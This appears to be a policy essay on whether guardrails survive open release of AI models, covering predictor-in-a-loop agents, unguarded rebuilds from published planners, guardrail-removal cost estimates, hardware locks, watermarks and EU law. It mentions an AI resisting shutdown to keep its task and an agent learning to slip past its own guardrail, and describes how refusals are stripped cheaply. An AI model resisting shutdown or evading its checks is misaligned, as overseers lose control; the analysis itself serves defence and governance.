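Jeff Hawkins also expects intelligence without dangerous goals, but his reasons come from neuroscience. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, he founded Numenta in 2005 and developed a theory there of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain. He argues that the neocortex learns a model of the world, while hunger, fear and the desire for status come mainly from older parts of the brain, so an engineer who copied only the neocortex would leave out those drives. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, reports that he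 concludes people overstate the risks of AI because they project human evils onto machines that lack our primal urges.

Hawkins supports open release in practice through his non-profit, the Thousand Brains Project, which publishes its designs, code and detailed documentation. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes the non-profit's first system, Monty. It is built from copies of one learning module, modelled on the columns of cells that repeat across the neocortex. Each module learns the shape of whole objects from a moving sensor, and the modules compare their guesses to agree on what the object is. Monty learns quickly from its own sensors, so the released design and code matter more than any set of trained weights.

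Hawkins is probably right that a copy of the neocortex would not develop a craving for status by itself. But Monty already moves its sensor to recognise things, a modest goal that its designers chose. A more useful robot would need more ambitious goals, and whoever builds it would choose them. Hawkins accepts this in his book *A Thousand Brains*, where he compares a model of the world to a map that a general can use to plan a war and a trader can use to plan a journey.

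Leaving out inherited drives may not prevent the behaviour that worries Bengio. He and his colleagues argued in 2025, much as Byrnes did about LeCun's design, that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to preserve itself. If so, a machine with no evolved fear of death could still resist a shutdown once it had a task. Hawkins's argument is strongest for a system with no task, but few people would build a robot without one.

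### Putting a predictor in a loop

Both proposals leave out goals that a person can put back. Suppose that someone has a predictor that estimates the probability of any event. A short program can ask it how likely each of several actions is to achieve a goal, carry out the best one, report the result and ask again. With a safety check, the program's rule is

a* = argmaxₐ Q(goal | a, h), provided that Q(harm | a, h) < c

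Here a is a possible action, a* is the one the program chooses, and h is the record of what has happened so far. Q is the predictor's estimate of a probability, and c is the highest risk of harm the program will accept.

This closely resembles LeCun's planning rule. The predictor serves as the world model, the question about the goal replaces the task cost, and the condition on harm is a hard constraint. None of these requires the predictor to have a goal. Someone with the program can delete the condition or set c to 1, and the predictor will still answer accurately.

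V-JEPA 2 shows that the method works on a small scale. Its main network had only learned to predict video, and the researchers turned it into a robot planner by adding a second predictive network and a search over possible actions.

Bengio's own design has a similar structure. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an external program, called a scaffold, that receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, while the Predictor forecasts their effects. Bengio and colleagues also put the guardrail in the scaffold, where it withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. In an open release, the Predictor and the scaffold would both be on the user's computer, and the user would only have to change the scaffold to remove the guardrail.

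Bengio and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that bad actors could turn the non-agentic system into an "unguarded agent" by asking it how to achieve a goal and feeding it the results of each action.

### Bengio's reply

In April 2026 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, put the objection to Bengio. Bengio accepted that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent and said he now plans to do so himself. People want agents, so LawZero's next step after the Predictor is to build an agent with the same kind of safety guarantee.

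His method trains one neural network both to choose actions and to predict harm. If different people trained the agent and the guardrail separately, a clever agent could learn which harmful actions the guardrail mistakes for safe ones. A developer who controls both can stop the agent from relying on cases where the guardrail is uncertain. The system also estimates how reliable each of its outputs is, so the guardrail can reject an action when the estimate is low.

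This is a good answer to Byrnes's worry about LeCun's design, that an agent will outwit its own guardrail. It does not apply to a person who changes the system, and Bengio does not claim that it does. He called the completely adversarial case "hopeless" and said that "somebody who wants to see humanity replaced by AIs could just remove the guardrail". Joint training might leave some caution in how the agent chooses its actions, which an attacker would have to train out. But that caution would be a trained behaviour, and experience with language models suggests that it would not last long.

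Some readers of Wiblin's summary of the interview doubt that a predictor in a loop would make a formidable agent. One commenter compares an army whose AI answers questions about where to aim with an army whose AI holds the gun. A system trained to act would probably be faster and better at long tasks. But that advantage gives people a reason to train the predictor further until it can act well, and open weights would let them. Another commenter expects many people to skip the loop and ask a Scientist AI how to build a superintelligent agent. Filtering goals out of the Predictor doesn't block that request, because it is a request for knowledge.

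In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that open weights speed up research, including his own group's work on safety, and spread power more widely. But once openly released models have dangerous capabilities, he thinks it becomes impossible to keep them from bad actors, who can delete the lines of code that contain the safety conditions or instruct the system to pursue destructive goals. The 2025 paper on Scientist AI calls for laws and for security measures around the system's use. Such measures suit a system kept on guarded computers, and most would fail if the public could download it. Bengio agrees with LeCun that AI can be safe by design, but he does not conclude that such a system can be safely released to the public.

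### Which is harder to add?

Adding knowledge to a model takes more work than adding a goal. Someone has to know which documents matter, collect them, and either train the model on them or supply them when asking a question. A goal can be one sentence, and the program that pursues it can be short. The same program works for every goal, whereas documents about viruses don't help someone who wants to attack a power station.

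The program does not supply skill. A predictor that has never acted may be poor at recovering from mistakes or carrying out a plan over several weeks, and its owner might need a good deal of data and training to improve it. This lack of skill resembles missing knowledge and could offer similar protection. That protection would weaken if LawZero built a capable agent from its Predictor and somebody released the agent.

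More people would also want to add missing goals than missing knowledge. Few people have a use for the details of biological weapons, and a biologist who needs them for a vaccine can give the model the relevant papers. But businesses everywhere want AI that carries out tasks, so thousands of people with no bad intentions would add goals to an open predictor and share their programs. A malicious user would only have to change the goal in one of these programs and remove the check for harm.

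A developer could combine the two methods by filtering the training data of a system that has no goals. The result could work as a general research assistant but not as a guardrail, because a Predictor that has never learned what makes a pathogen more dangerous cannot reliably warn that an experiment would do so. The developer could release the filtered version and keep a fully informed one to check the actions of other systems, but the fully informed version would be safe from misuse only while its weights stayed private.

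## What a published architecture gives away, and what rebuilding costs

Keeping a model's weights private protects its guardrail from tampering, but if the developer has published the architecture, other people can build the same kind of system without the guardrail. LeCun wants researchers to publish new architectures and open their platforms, so his case for safe design has to address people who build without a guardrail as well as those who remove one.

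### Paper, code and weights

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, treats openness as several separate choices. A laboratory can be more or less open about its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. More organisations could then build systems close to the state of the art.

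Bostrom's list does not include trained weights, which matter a great deal now. The developer has already used the computing power and data needed to produce them, so releasing them removes the two barriers he expected to remain.

| Release | What a stranger still needs for a working system | How the stranger gets an unguarded one |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Code, data, computing power for training, and the skill to fill in missing details | Builds it without the guardrail |
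| Paper and training code | Data and computing power for training | Deletes the guardrail before training |
| Weights and the code that runs them | Enough computing power to run the model | Removes the guardrail from the finished model |

Leaving the guardrail out of a rebuild avoids most of the obstacles to removing it from a trained system. A planner trained without the guardrail never learns the caution that a critic and policy can keep after someone deletes the guardrail. Tamper-resistant training doesn't prevent this, because it protects only the weights it was applied to, and the rebuilder trains new ones.

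Developers can also leave out a guardrail without bad intentions. A small company that rebuilds a planner from a paper might skip the guardrail because it takes time to test or makes the planner slower. Bostrom argued that developers in a close race cannot adopt safety measures that reduce performance without falling behind, and that with enough competitors, at least one team will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. He was writing about the race to superintelligence, but the same pressure applies to any guardrail that puts its user at a disadvantage.

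Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI and its partners released in August 2022, is an early example of an optional guardrail. The release included weights, code and a filter that checked finished images for sexually explicit content. Because the filter was separate from the generator, people who wrote their own programs to run the generator could leave the filter out without retraining anything. A guardrail objective is part of the planner's calculation, not a check on the finished result, but someone who writes a new planner for a released world model can leave the objective out in the same way.

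Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. LeCun's proposal to share guardrail objectives fits this view. A laboratory could publish its guardrails and the tests they passed while keeping its best world model private. Careful builders would benefit, though perhaps less than they hoped, because a guardrail that reads one world model's internal states may be useless with another.

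### What AMI Labs publishes

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, describes systems that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails", and says it will work with academic researchers "via open publications and open source". Becher (2026), in *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, reports that the company will publish research and contribute open-source tools while developing products it can license commercially.

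Most early papers by the company's staff came from work for previous employers such as Meta, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). On 5 October 2026 the company's researchers released their own paper and code. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with several levels, each of which predicts further ahead and in less detail than the level below. All five authors, including LeCun, list the company as an affiliation.

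The top level chooses the actions a that minimise

‖ẑ_H − g‖²

Here ẑ_H is the predicted state at the end of the plan and g is the goal, both expressed as lists of numbers. The first state in the top level's plan becomes the target for the level below, which makes a more detailed plan to reach it. The bottom level chooses the movements. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18 per cent of trials with one level and 73 per cent with three, and the three-level planner needed less computing.

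Every level minimises only its distance from a goal or target. As with V-JEPA 2, the published objective has no guardrail term, so anyone who copies the design faithfully gets a planner without guardrails.

The paper gives the sizes of the networks, the learning rates and the number of passes through the data, all of which would help an outsider rebuild the system. Some of the training used about 74,500 episodes from DROID, a public collection of robot videos. The networks are small by current standards, so computing power is not much of an obstacle.

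A paper can save a lot of work by reporting what a design needs. On the DROID videos, for example, the planner scored zero until the team added a training term that made the network infer which action connected two successive states. Without it, the network learned to recognise the background and ignored the robot arm. Other researchers had used similar terms before, but someone with only the general idea of a multi-level planner would have had to discover that this one needed it. Anyone rebuilding the planner would keep this term because the planner fails without it, but they could leave out a guardrail term and the planner would still work.

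Someone indifferent to guardrails can use this planner as published, but adding a guardrail might take new research. The higher levels tend to lose details that change too quickly to predict far ahead. In a simulation with four rooms, they kept track of the agent but became worse at locating a second object that moved independently and sometimes jumped to a random place. A person walking around a house is somewhat like that object. If so, a guardrail that reads only the top level might lack accurate information about where people are, and the designer would also need guardrails at lower levels, which predict less far ahead. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

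AMI Labs' commercial plans could widen this gap. Hospitals and factories will probably insist on guardrails, so the company may do its most careful safety work for the products it licenses. If it keeps that work private while publishing its planners, the public will get the architecture without the guardrails. To follow LeCun's 2024 lecture, which called for guardrails to be shared, the company would have to publish them too.

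Some competitors control access more tightly. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a world model that generates and simulates scenes, and invites requests for early access. A company that approves each early user can refuse the ones it distrusts. If it also keeps its training methods secret, outsiders have to rediscover them before they can build an unguarded equivalent. However, this control also concentrates power, which LeCun objects to.

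Bostrom considers a compromise in which a project publishes freely while its systems are far from dangerous and stops as they approach that point. Early results would probably have spread anyway by the time they mattered. This would suit AMI Labs, whose planning software is still at the stage of simulated mazes. But Bostrom points out that a laboratory that can stop publishing later has not credibly committed to sharing advanced AI, and preventing a monopoly was one of the main reasons to be open. LeCun's political argument depends on openness continuing when the systems become powerful, which is also when omitting a guardrail becomes most dangerous.

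### Project Tapestry's local copies

Project Tapestry, the open language-model platform that LeCun advises, raises the problem of guardrails being removed rather than omitted. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page promises that any partner can make a version of the shared model that the partner will "fully own and control". Its *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), on a planning meeting in Paris in May, adds that fine-tuning, safety work and deployment "can happen locally".

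The meeting's organisers gave up central control on a principle that Christopher Nguyễn of Aitomatic called "anti-capture", meaning that nobody who joined the project should lose access because somebody else changed strategy. He wanted the architecture to guarantee this, so that partners would not have to rely on promises. Tapestry's founders chose independence, which is hard to reconcile with a shared guardrail that partners could not remove, because whoever designed the guardrail would keep some control over every copy.

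The consortium can do more to protect the shared model. Dean Wampler of IBM proposed that maintainers review each partner's changes to the weights, keep a history of them and reverse the bad ones. The technical website for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* lists a provisional group responsible for "safety-preservation constraints" and another that will decide what evidence a safety claim requires. If these groups do their work well, they could stop one partner's careless training from weakening the shared model, but they would have no authority over a version that a partner makes for itself.

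Partners may also find it harder than they expect to add local guardrails. In September 2026 the project reported that training on cultural material had changed how a model answered surveys about values, but had not significantly changed its behaviour in open-ended use. The experiment concerned culture rather than safety, but a partner that checks its safety training only with direct questions could similarly end up with a model that describes the rules correctly but does not follow them in open-ended use.

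The project plans to build a small base model by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale one from summer 2027, if it can find the computing power, data and money. Its own models are therefore not yet strong enough for the loss of a guardrail to matter much, and the partners have time to decide what they will release.

### The most that a guardrail can cost to defeat

A rational attacker never pays more to remove a guardrail than it would cost to get an equally capable system without one. The protection a guardrail gives is therefore

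barrier = min(R, B, S)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- R is the cost of removing the guardrail from the released model.
- B is the cost of building an equivalent system without it.
- S is the cost of the cheapest substitute, such as a comparable open model with fewer safeguards or a copy that somebody else has already altered.

For popular language models, S is often close to zero. A new architecture may have no substitute at first, so R and B matter more. If the developer publishes only a paper, there is no model to tamper with, and the barrier is B. The paper lowers B because rebuilders don't have to make its discoveries themselves. Publishing training code lowers B further.

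B may also be less than the developer spent. Developers train general models on a great deal of data that a particular criminal doesn't need, and someone who wants only one dangerous ability might manage with a smaller system.

Even a perfect guardrail, with R equal to B, gets weaker as computing becomes cheaper. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together these make training about 4.2 times cheaper each year. Algorithmic progress comes in jumps and may not continue at that rate, so 1.4 serves as a cautious figure and 4.2 as a faster one. If costs fall by a factor of d each year, then after t years

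B(t) = B₀ / dᵗ

Take a training run that costs $10 million today, roughly the estimated cost of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences:

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after 3 years | Time until below $100,000 | Time until below $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | $3.6 million | 13.7 years | 20.5 years |
| 4.2-fold | $135,000 | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |

At the faster rate, no guardrail on such a model, however well designed, could keep out someone with $100,000 for much more than three years.

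The limit could be lower still for the architecture that LeCun prefers. In Belshaw's transcript of the UN speech, LeCun explains that language models need enormous computing power because they have to store so much factual knowledge. A robot's world model might need far less computing power, in which case strangers could rebuild it more cheaply. That saving may shrink as the field grows. French Tech Journal reports that RoboJEPA, another project from the company's researchers, already has 8 billion weights (parameters).

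### How far current methods fall short

Current guardrails for language models are far from this limit. The longest attack in the Deep Ignorance study of data filtering cost only about $200 in computing, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Fully restoring the missing knowledge could cost more, because the researchers stopped there, or less if the attacker rewrites the weights first.

Suppose that a developer wants removal to cost at least $10,000 in three years' time. The cost today then has to be

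R₀ = $10,000 × d³

The guardrail would have to cost about $27,000 to defeat if costs fall 1.4-fold a year, or about $740,000 if they fall 4.2-fold. Those figures are about 140 and 3,700 times the existing $200 cost, which would fall to about $73 at the slower rate or less than $3 at the faster one.

The larger figure may be too pessimistic. Cheaper hardware helps with both removal and rebuilding, but a better way to train new models does not necessarily make an old one easier to alter. Removal methods also improve, as those for removing refusals did between 2022 and 2024, though perhaps at a different rate.

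If removal costs fall more slowly than rebuilding costs, rebuilding eventually becomes cheaper. For example, a guardrail might cost $1 million to remove from a model that costs $10 million to rebuild. If removal gets 1.4 times cheaper each year and rebuilding 4.2 times cheaper, the two costs meet after about two years, at roughly $490,000. After that, making the guardrail harder to remove would add no protection, because attackers would build their own system instead.

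### Larger models, scarce data and skill

The $200 figure comes from a small model, and the most dangerous models may be much larger. A simple assumption is that removal cost grows as a power of model size:

C = C₀ · (N / N₀)ᵏ

Here C₀ is the cost for a model with N₀ parameters, C is the cost for one with N parameters, and k says how fast the cost grows. If k is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to tamper with. Starting from $200 at 7 billion parameters, the following values of k would keep the barrier above $10,000 for three years:

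| Model size | Costs fall 1.4-fold a year | Costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | k = 2.1 | k = 3.6 |
| 700 billion parameters | k = 1.1 | k = 1.8 |

Each training step takes computing power roughly in proportion to the model's size, so k would be about 1 if larger models needed the same number of steps. The cost for 700 billion parameters would then be $20,000 today, which just misses even the easier target. But larger models usually learn more from each example, and they may work out missing facts from related ones. Both would reduce the number of steps and push k below 1. Nobody seems to have published measurements of k for filtered models, which would show whether the results of testing a guardrail on a small model apply to a large one.

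Data can cost far more than computing. The biology dataset behind the Deep Ignorance study cost about a thousand times as much as the computing for the longest attack, and cheaper chips do not make expert knowledge cheaper. Data could therefore be the main barrier for the first attacker, but not for later attackers who copy the data. This barrier may be lower for a planner that lacks certain skills than for a language model that lacks biology knowledge, because researchers already publish large robot datasets for ordinary purposes.

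Lack of skill is a weaker barrier than it used to be. Fine-tuning a large model, or rebuilding one from a paper, takes engineers who can diagnose failed training runs. AI agents can now do much of that work, and AI companies are trying to automate the rest. Someone with access to a capable agent can pay for computing in place of the skill they lack, and this gets cheaper every year. An agent with working guardrails might refuse to help, but an open model with its guardrails removed would not.

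### When a temporary barrier is worth having

A guardrail that costs R today keeps out an attacker with a budget of b for

t = ln(R / b) / ln(d) years

Making a guardrail ten times as expensive to remove adds almost seven years of protection if the cost of removal falls 1.4-fold a year, but only about 19 months if it falls 4.2-fold. Either delay could be valuable if someone uses it to prepare. A software company might need only a few months to fix the flaws a new model can find, while developing and stockpiling a vaccine may take years.

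The value of a removal cost also depends on what else the attacker has to pay for. Making a biological weapon requires a laboratory, materials and people who know how to use them, and another $10,000 would hardly deter anyone who can afford all that. Online fraud has few other costs, so the same $10,000 would deter many more people. A modest removal cost therefore does least to prevent some of the harms that worry people most.

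Data filtering is inexpensive, so it can be worthwhile even if it provides only a short delay. It is not worthwhile if it leads a developer to release a model that would otherwise have stayed private, because copies remain available after the guardrail stops working. A developer who relies on a guardrail expected to last three years should have reason to think the model will be harmless after that.

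A guardrail has to last only until many people can cheaply build an unguarded system of the same ability. After that, removing the guardrail from an old model adds little to the danger. For a new architecture, the guardrail therefore has to last through the first few years, when hardly anyone can rebuild the system. Publishing a detailed paper and training code shortens that period, and releasing the weights lets people skip rebuilding altogether.

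## Locks outside the model: hardware, cryptography, licences and law

Anyone who has all the files of a released model can change any guardrail in them. A lock outside the model, such as a chip that runs only approved programs or a law with penalties, might still constrain that person. It could also constrain people who build a system without a guardrail, which no protection inside a released model can do. But each of these locks takes away some of the freedom people want from open release.

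### Chips that check a program before running it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for a hardware lock before the US Senate in July 2023. In his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he lists four lines of research on AI that is safe by design, but notes that none of them deals with people who deliberately deploy an unsafe system instead. Russell thinks it is essentially impossible to police the spread of software, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He therefore suggests that computers check every program before running it and run only those known to be safe, rather than anything not known to be malicious, as they do today.

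The simplest check uses a digital signature. An authority approves a model and signs its file with a secret key, and the chip verifies the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one weight invalidates the signature, so the chip would not run a copy whose guardrail had been removed. It would also not run a copy that a school had fine-tuned on its own language until the authority signed that version. LeCun wants the public to fine-tune a shared model, but under this scheme every version would need approval. Russell prefers a check that doesn't depend on such authorities, in which each program comes with a proof of its safety.

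Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make this the basis of a general plan for controlling advanced AI. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. They start from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s:

1. People write a specification, an exact statement of what a program must and must not do.
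2. An AI system writes a program, along with a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A small, trusted checker in the hardware goes through the proof line by line.
4. The chip runs the program only if the proof is valid.

A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check, and one checker for general mathematics is only 300 lines long. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the program, so anyone could modify an open model and run the result if they could prove it still met the specification. This would leave the public much more freedom than signatures would.

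Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that some parts of their plan do not exist yet. They expected neural networks to be too messy to verify, so AI would first have to convert what a network has learned into ordinary code. AI has become much better at writing computer-checked proofs since 2023, so the harder problem now is probably specifying what to prove. A rule that nobody may enter a computer system without valid credentials is fairly easy to state formally, but a rule that an AI system must never do serious harm is not.

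LeCun's planner suits this method better than a language model does. A proof could leave the neural networks unexplained and establish only that the planner never carries out a plan unless

Σₜ G(sₜ) ≤ c

Here G is the guardrail cost and sₜ is the predicted state, as in LeCun's planning rule, and c is the highest total the specification allows. The guardrail is a separate part of the code, which makes it easy to delete but also makes it easy to verify that the planner checks every plan.

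An attacker could satisfy this condition by replacing G with a function that always returns zero, so the specification would also have to fix G. The attacker could then retrain the world model to represent a collision with numbers that G scores as harmless. To prevent this, the specification would have to freeze the world model, which would stop the public from adapting it, or require a proof that its predictions are accurate. Nobody knows how to prove this accuracy for a robot in an ordinary home. The proof would therefore guarantee that the robot checks its plans, but not that the check detects danger.

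### Who would have to adopt the hardware

Phones and computers already contain secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that store secret keys and keep sensitive operations separate from other software. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Apple's and Intel's versions as early steps. An enclave meant for AI would have to protect a much larger computation, and protect it even from the chip's owner.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design of this kind, called a flexHEG. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that can read everything going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases its secret keys, and it can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The second processor can enforce rules about what the chip runs. It might also require an update every three months or so and block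 the chip until the owner installs it. An update could add a rule that stops the chip from running a model found to be dangerous, which would partly restore the developer's ability to recall a model after an open release.

A flexHEG could also keep a model's weights encrypted, so that only approved devices with the safeguards running can decrypt them. Users could then run the model privately on their own premises, but not copy or alter it.

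| Lock | Who can read the weights | Which altered versions run on a locked chip | What runs on an ordinary chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Anyone | Those an authority has signed | Every version |
| Proof of safety | Anyone | Those that come with a valid proof | Every version |
| Encrypted weights | Nobody outside the device | Those the device's rules allow | Nothing, unless the weights leak |

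The third lock works even if ordinary chips remain on sale, but it requires developers not to release the weights openly, and it fails if anyone extracts them. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, the weights leaked within a week.

The other two locks are compatible with public weights but need nearly universal adoption. Tegmark and Omohundro would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to take part. Petrie and colleagues imagine a gradual path in which governments first require the devices in data centres that handle export-controlled models. If governments later agreed on international rules, inspectors would monitor chip factories and keep a register of powerful chips. Even then, a country that can make its own chips could leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones.

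Petrie and colleagues expect flexHEGs to govern only the models that need the most computing power, because determined people will always find some unlocked chips. Many of the uncensored language models on Hugging Face already run on laptops and home graphics cards, and the planners that LeCun's company has published are small. A lock on data-centre chips would not affect any of these. The hardware is also a long way from general use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) aimed for a design that companies could deploy by 2027, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described flexHEGs as still conceptual.

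A chip also cannot detect how its owner will use an answer. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching for flaws in a computer system, which is the same computation whether the owner plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. Without outside information, a guardrail on the chip could only block the search for everyone or allow it for everyone.

### Proving that a feature will survive

Cryptographers have tried to build a watermark into open weights that nobody can remove without ruining the model. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets someone with a secret key recognise the model's text. Most watermarks alter the program that picks each word, so anyone with the code can delete them. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark placed in the weights instead.

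They define "unremovable" by means of a game:

1. The developer generates a secret key and uses it to watermark a model.
2. The attacker receives the watermarked weights, but not the key or the original weights.
3. The attacker returns a changed model.
4. The attacker wins if the changed model has no detectable watermark and is still close enough to the original in quality.

The watermark is unremovable if every attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of winning. The definition requires the attacker to preserve quality because otherwise the attacker could win by returning random numbers.

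The method changes the model's biases, which are fixed numbers that make each token a little more or less likely. The developer adds a random amount to each:

w′ = w + Δ

Here w is the list of original biases, w′ is the released list, and Δ holds the random changes, which also serve as the secret key. Each change is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation ε. To test a text, the developer adds up the values of Δ for the distinct tokens in it. The total is near zero for ordinary text and positive for watermarked text, because positive changes make the model more likely to produce those tokens.

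To remove the watermark, the attacker has to move the biases back towards w without knowing which way that is. With n tokens in the vocabulary there are n independent directions, and a guess makes very little progress in the right one. The sizes of the two changes are roughly

adding the watermark: ε√n  removing it: at least εn / √(log n)

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the second is about 57 times the first, ignoring the constants that the theory leaves out, and a change that large would wreck the model.

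The proof makes two strong assumptions about the attacker. The first is that the attacker has no better guess about the original biases than the released ones, so the proof fails if the developer has ever published an unwatermarked version. The second, which applies to detection from text, is that the attacker changes only the biases in the last layer. Christ and colleagues argue that other changes would not help much, but leave the proof to future work. They also accept that someone who can train an equally good model will always escape the watermark.

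In tests on OPT, an older family of open models, the detector recognised at least 80 per cent of passages of about 300 tokens once ε reached 0.5. The attack added more random noise to the biases. When this noise was the same size as the watermark, detection stayed above 80 per cent for ε of 0.6 or more. With twice as much noise and ε at 1, detection was still at least 50 per cent, but text quality had fallen to zero out of 100. Weaker watermarks are much less reliable. With ε at 0.3, the guarantee is only meaningful once a text has about 125 different tokens, and most of the test responses had fewer than 100.

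A more recent method, *OpenStamp* (2026), also changes weights near the model's output. It resists paraphrasing and fine-tuning better than the earlier methods it was compared with, but its detector has no statistical guarantee yet.

These watermarks have a legal use. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that since 2 August 2026 certain AI systems in the European Union have had to mark the content they generate. A durable watermark could help investigators identify which open model wrote a text, but it would not show who ran the model or stop it from writing the text.

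### Why a guardrail is harder to make unremovable

In Christ and colleagues' game, the attacker cannot win reliably because the original biases are secret. LeCun's planner has no such secret, so anyone who reads its code can see which term to delete.

An attacker can also check whether a guardrail is gone by asking the model a question it is meant to refuse, and so can try one method after another until something works. This is harder with a watermark, because the attacker cannot be sure it has been removed without the key.

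A watermark also has almost no downside for the user, because a model can word the same answer in many ways and the watermark only slightly shifts the choice among them. A guardrail, by contrast, has to block something the attacker wants. Christ and colleagues measure lost quality by how far the changed biases are from the original ones. Removing a model's refusals may change its biases only slightly, and the attacker would consider the result an improvement.

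A comparable proof for guardrails would have to show that every change that restores the forbidden ability also damages the permitted ones, for any attacker who spends less than it would cost to build a new system. SEAM, a self-destructive training method, is designed to do something similar for one kind of change, but it has no such proof. The watermark result shows that open weights can hold a feature that is hard to remove when the attacker lacks a piece of information, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a feature that anyone can test for.

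### Licences

A licence permits people to use a model on stated terms, which could include a ban on disabling safeguards. The developer could then sue someone who broke the ban, or ask a website to take down the altered copy. But the developer must first find the person or the copy, and Casper and colleagues note that developers generally cannot monitor open-weight models. Taking down one copy also leaves the others in place. A licence may restrain a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but it does little against an anonymous hobbyist and even less against a criminal.

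A strict ban could also disqualify the model from open-source status under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), takes the right to modify to mean that people can alter the model without payment "or other restrictions".

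The Commission allows safety terms that reasonably restrict use in areas of significant risk, if the terms are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. A clause against using a model to attack computer networks could meet that test. It is less clear whether a clause against removing the guardrail would qualify, because it restricts modification rather than use. A developer who valued the clause more than the exemption could keep it and meet the documentation requirements.

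### What the AI Act requires of releasers and modifiers

The exemption frees open-source developers from the technical documentation requirements and, if they are based outside the Union, from having to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but none of these obligations requires a guardrail.

The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, even if the model is openly released. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models, ordering changes or a recall, and imposing fines of up to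 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall order can make the developer stop offering an open model but does not delete copies that other people hold.

Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Its *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold.

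Removing a guardrail takes far less computing power than the threshold of a third of the original amount. In O'Brien and colleagues' study of data filtering, the longest attack used about 300 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion. Computing power for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the attack took about 0.055 per cent of the original amount, or about one six-hundredth of the threshold. Removing refusals usually takes far less than that.

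The one-third test measures the effort that went into a modification, but the danger depends on what the modification changed. Lawyers writing for the blog Technology's Legal Edge have seen fairly small fine-tuning datasets quickly and materially change what open-weight models can do. The Commission's underlying standard is a significant change, and the fraction is only an indication of one, so a regulator could argue that someone who strips the refusals from a very capable model has significantly changed its systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say.

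The original developer may carry more of the responsibility. The Commission shifts duties to large-scale modifiers on the grounds that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the risks they create. But developers can easily foresee that refusals will be removed cheaply, because researchers have documented this since 2023. They should arguably assess that risk before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

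These rules might not cover LeCun's planners at all. The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model includes the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission gives a model of weather or physical systems as an example of one that doesn't qualify, even after a large training run. A robot's world model looks more like that example than like a chatbot. But a planner with human-level abilities would probably still count as general-purpose, because the Commission makes exceptions for models that can do a wide range of tasks.

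### A legal duty to have safeguards

The Union has come closer to requiring a guardrail in one area. In July 2026 it amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, which from 2 December 2026 bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the ban applies to a developer when the system is intended for this purpose, or when it produces such material in a foreseeable and reproducible way and lacks "reasonable technical safeguards" to prevent this and correct reported misuse.

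Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the law's preamble mentions filtering training data, refusal training, and filters on requests and results. Filtering training data is the hardest of these to undo after an open release. Altered open image generators are already common tools for making abuse images, so a developer can hardly call their misuse unforeseeable. It is still unresolved whether a safeguard that any user can delete counts as reasonable.

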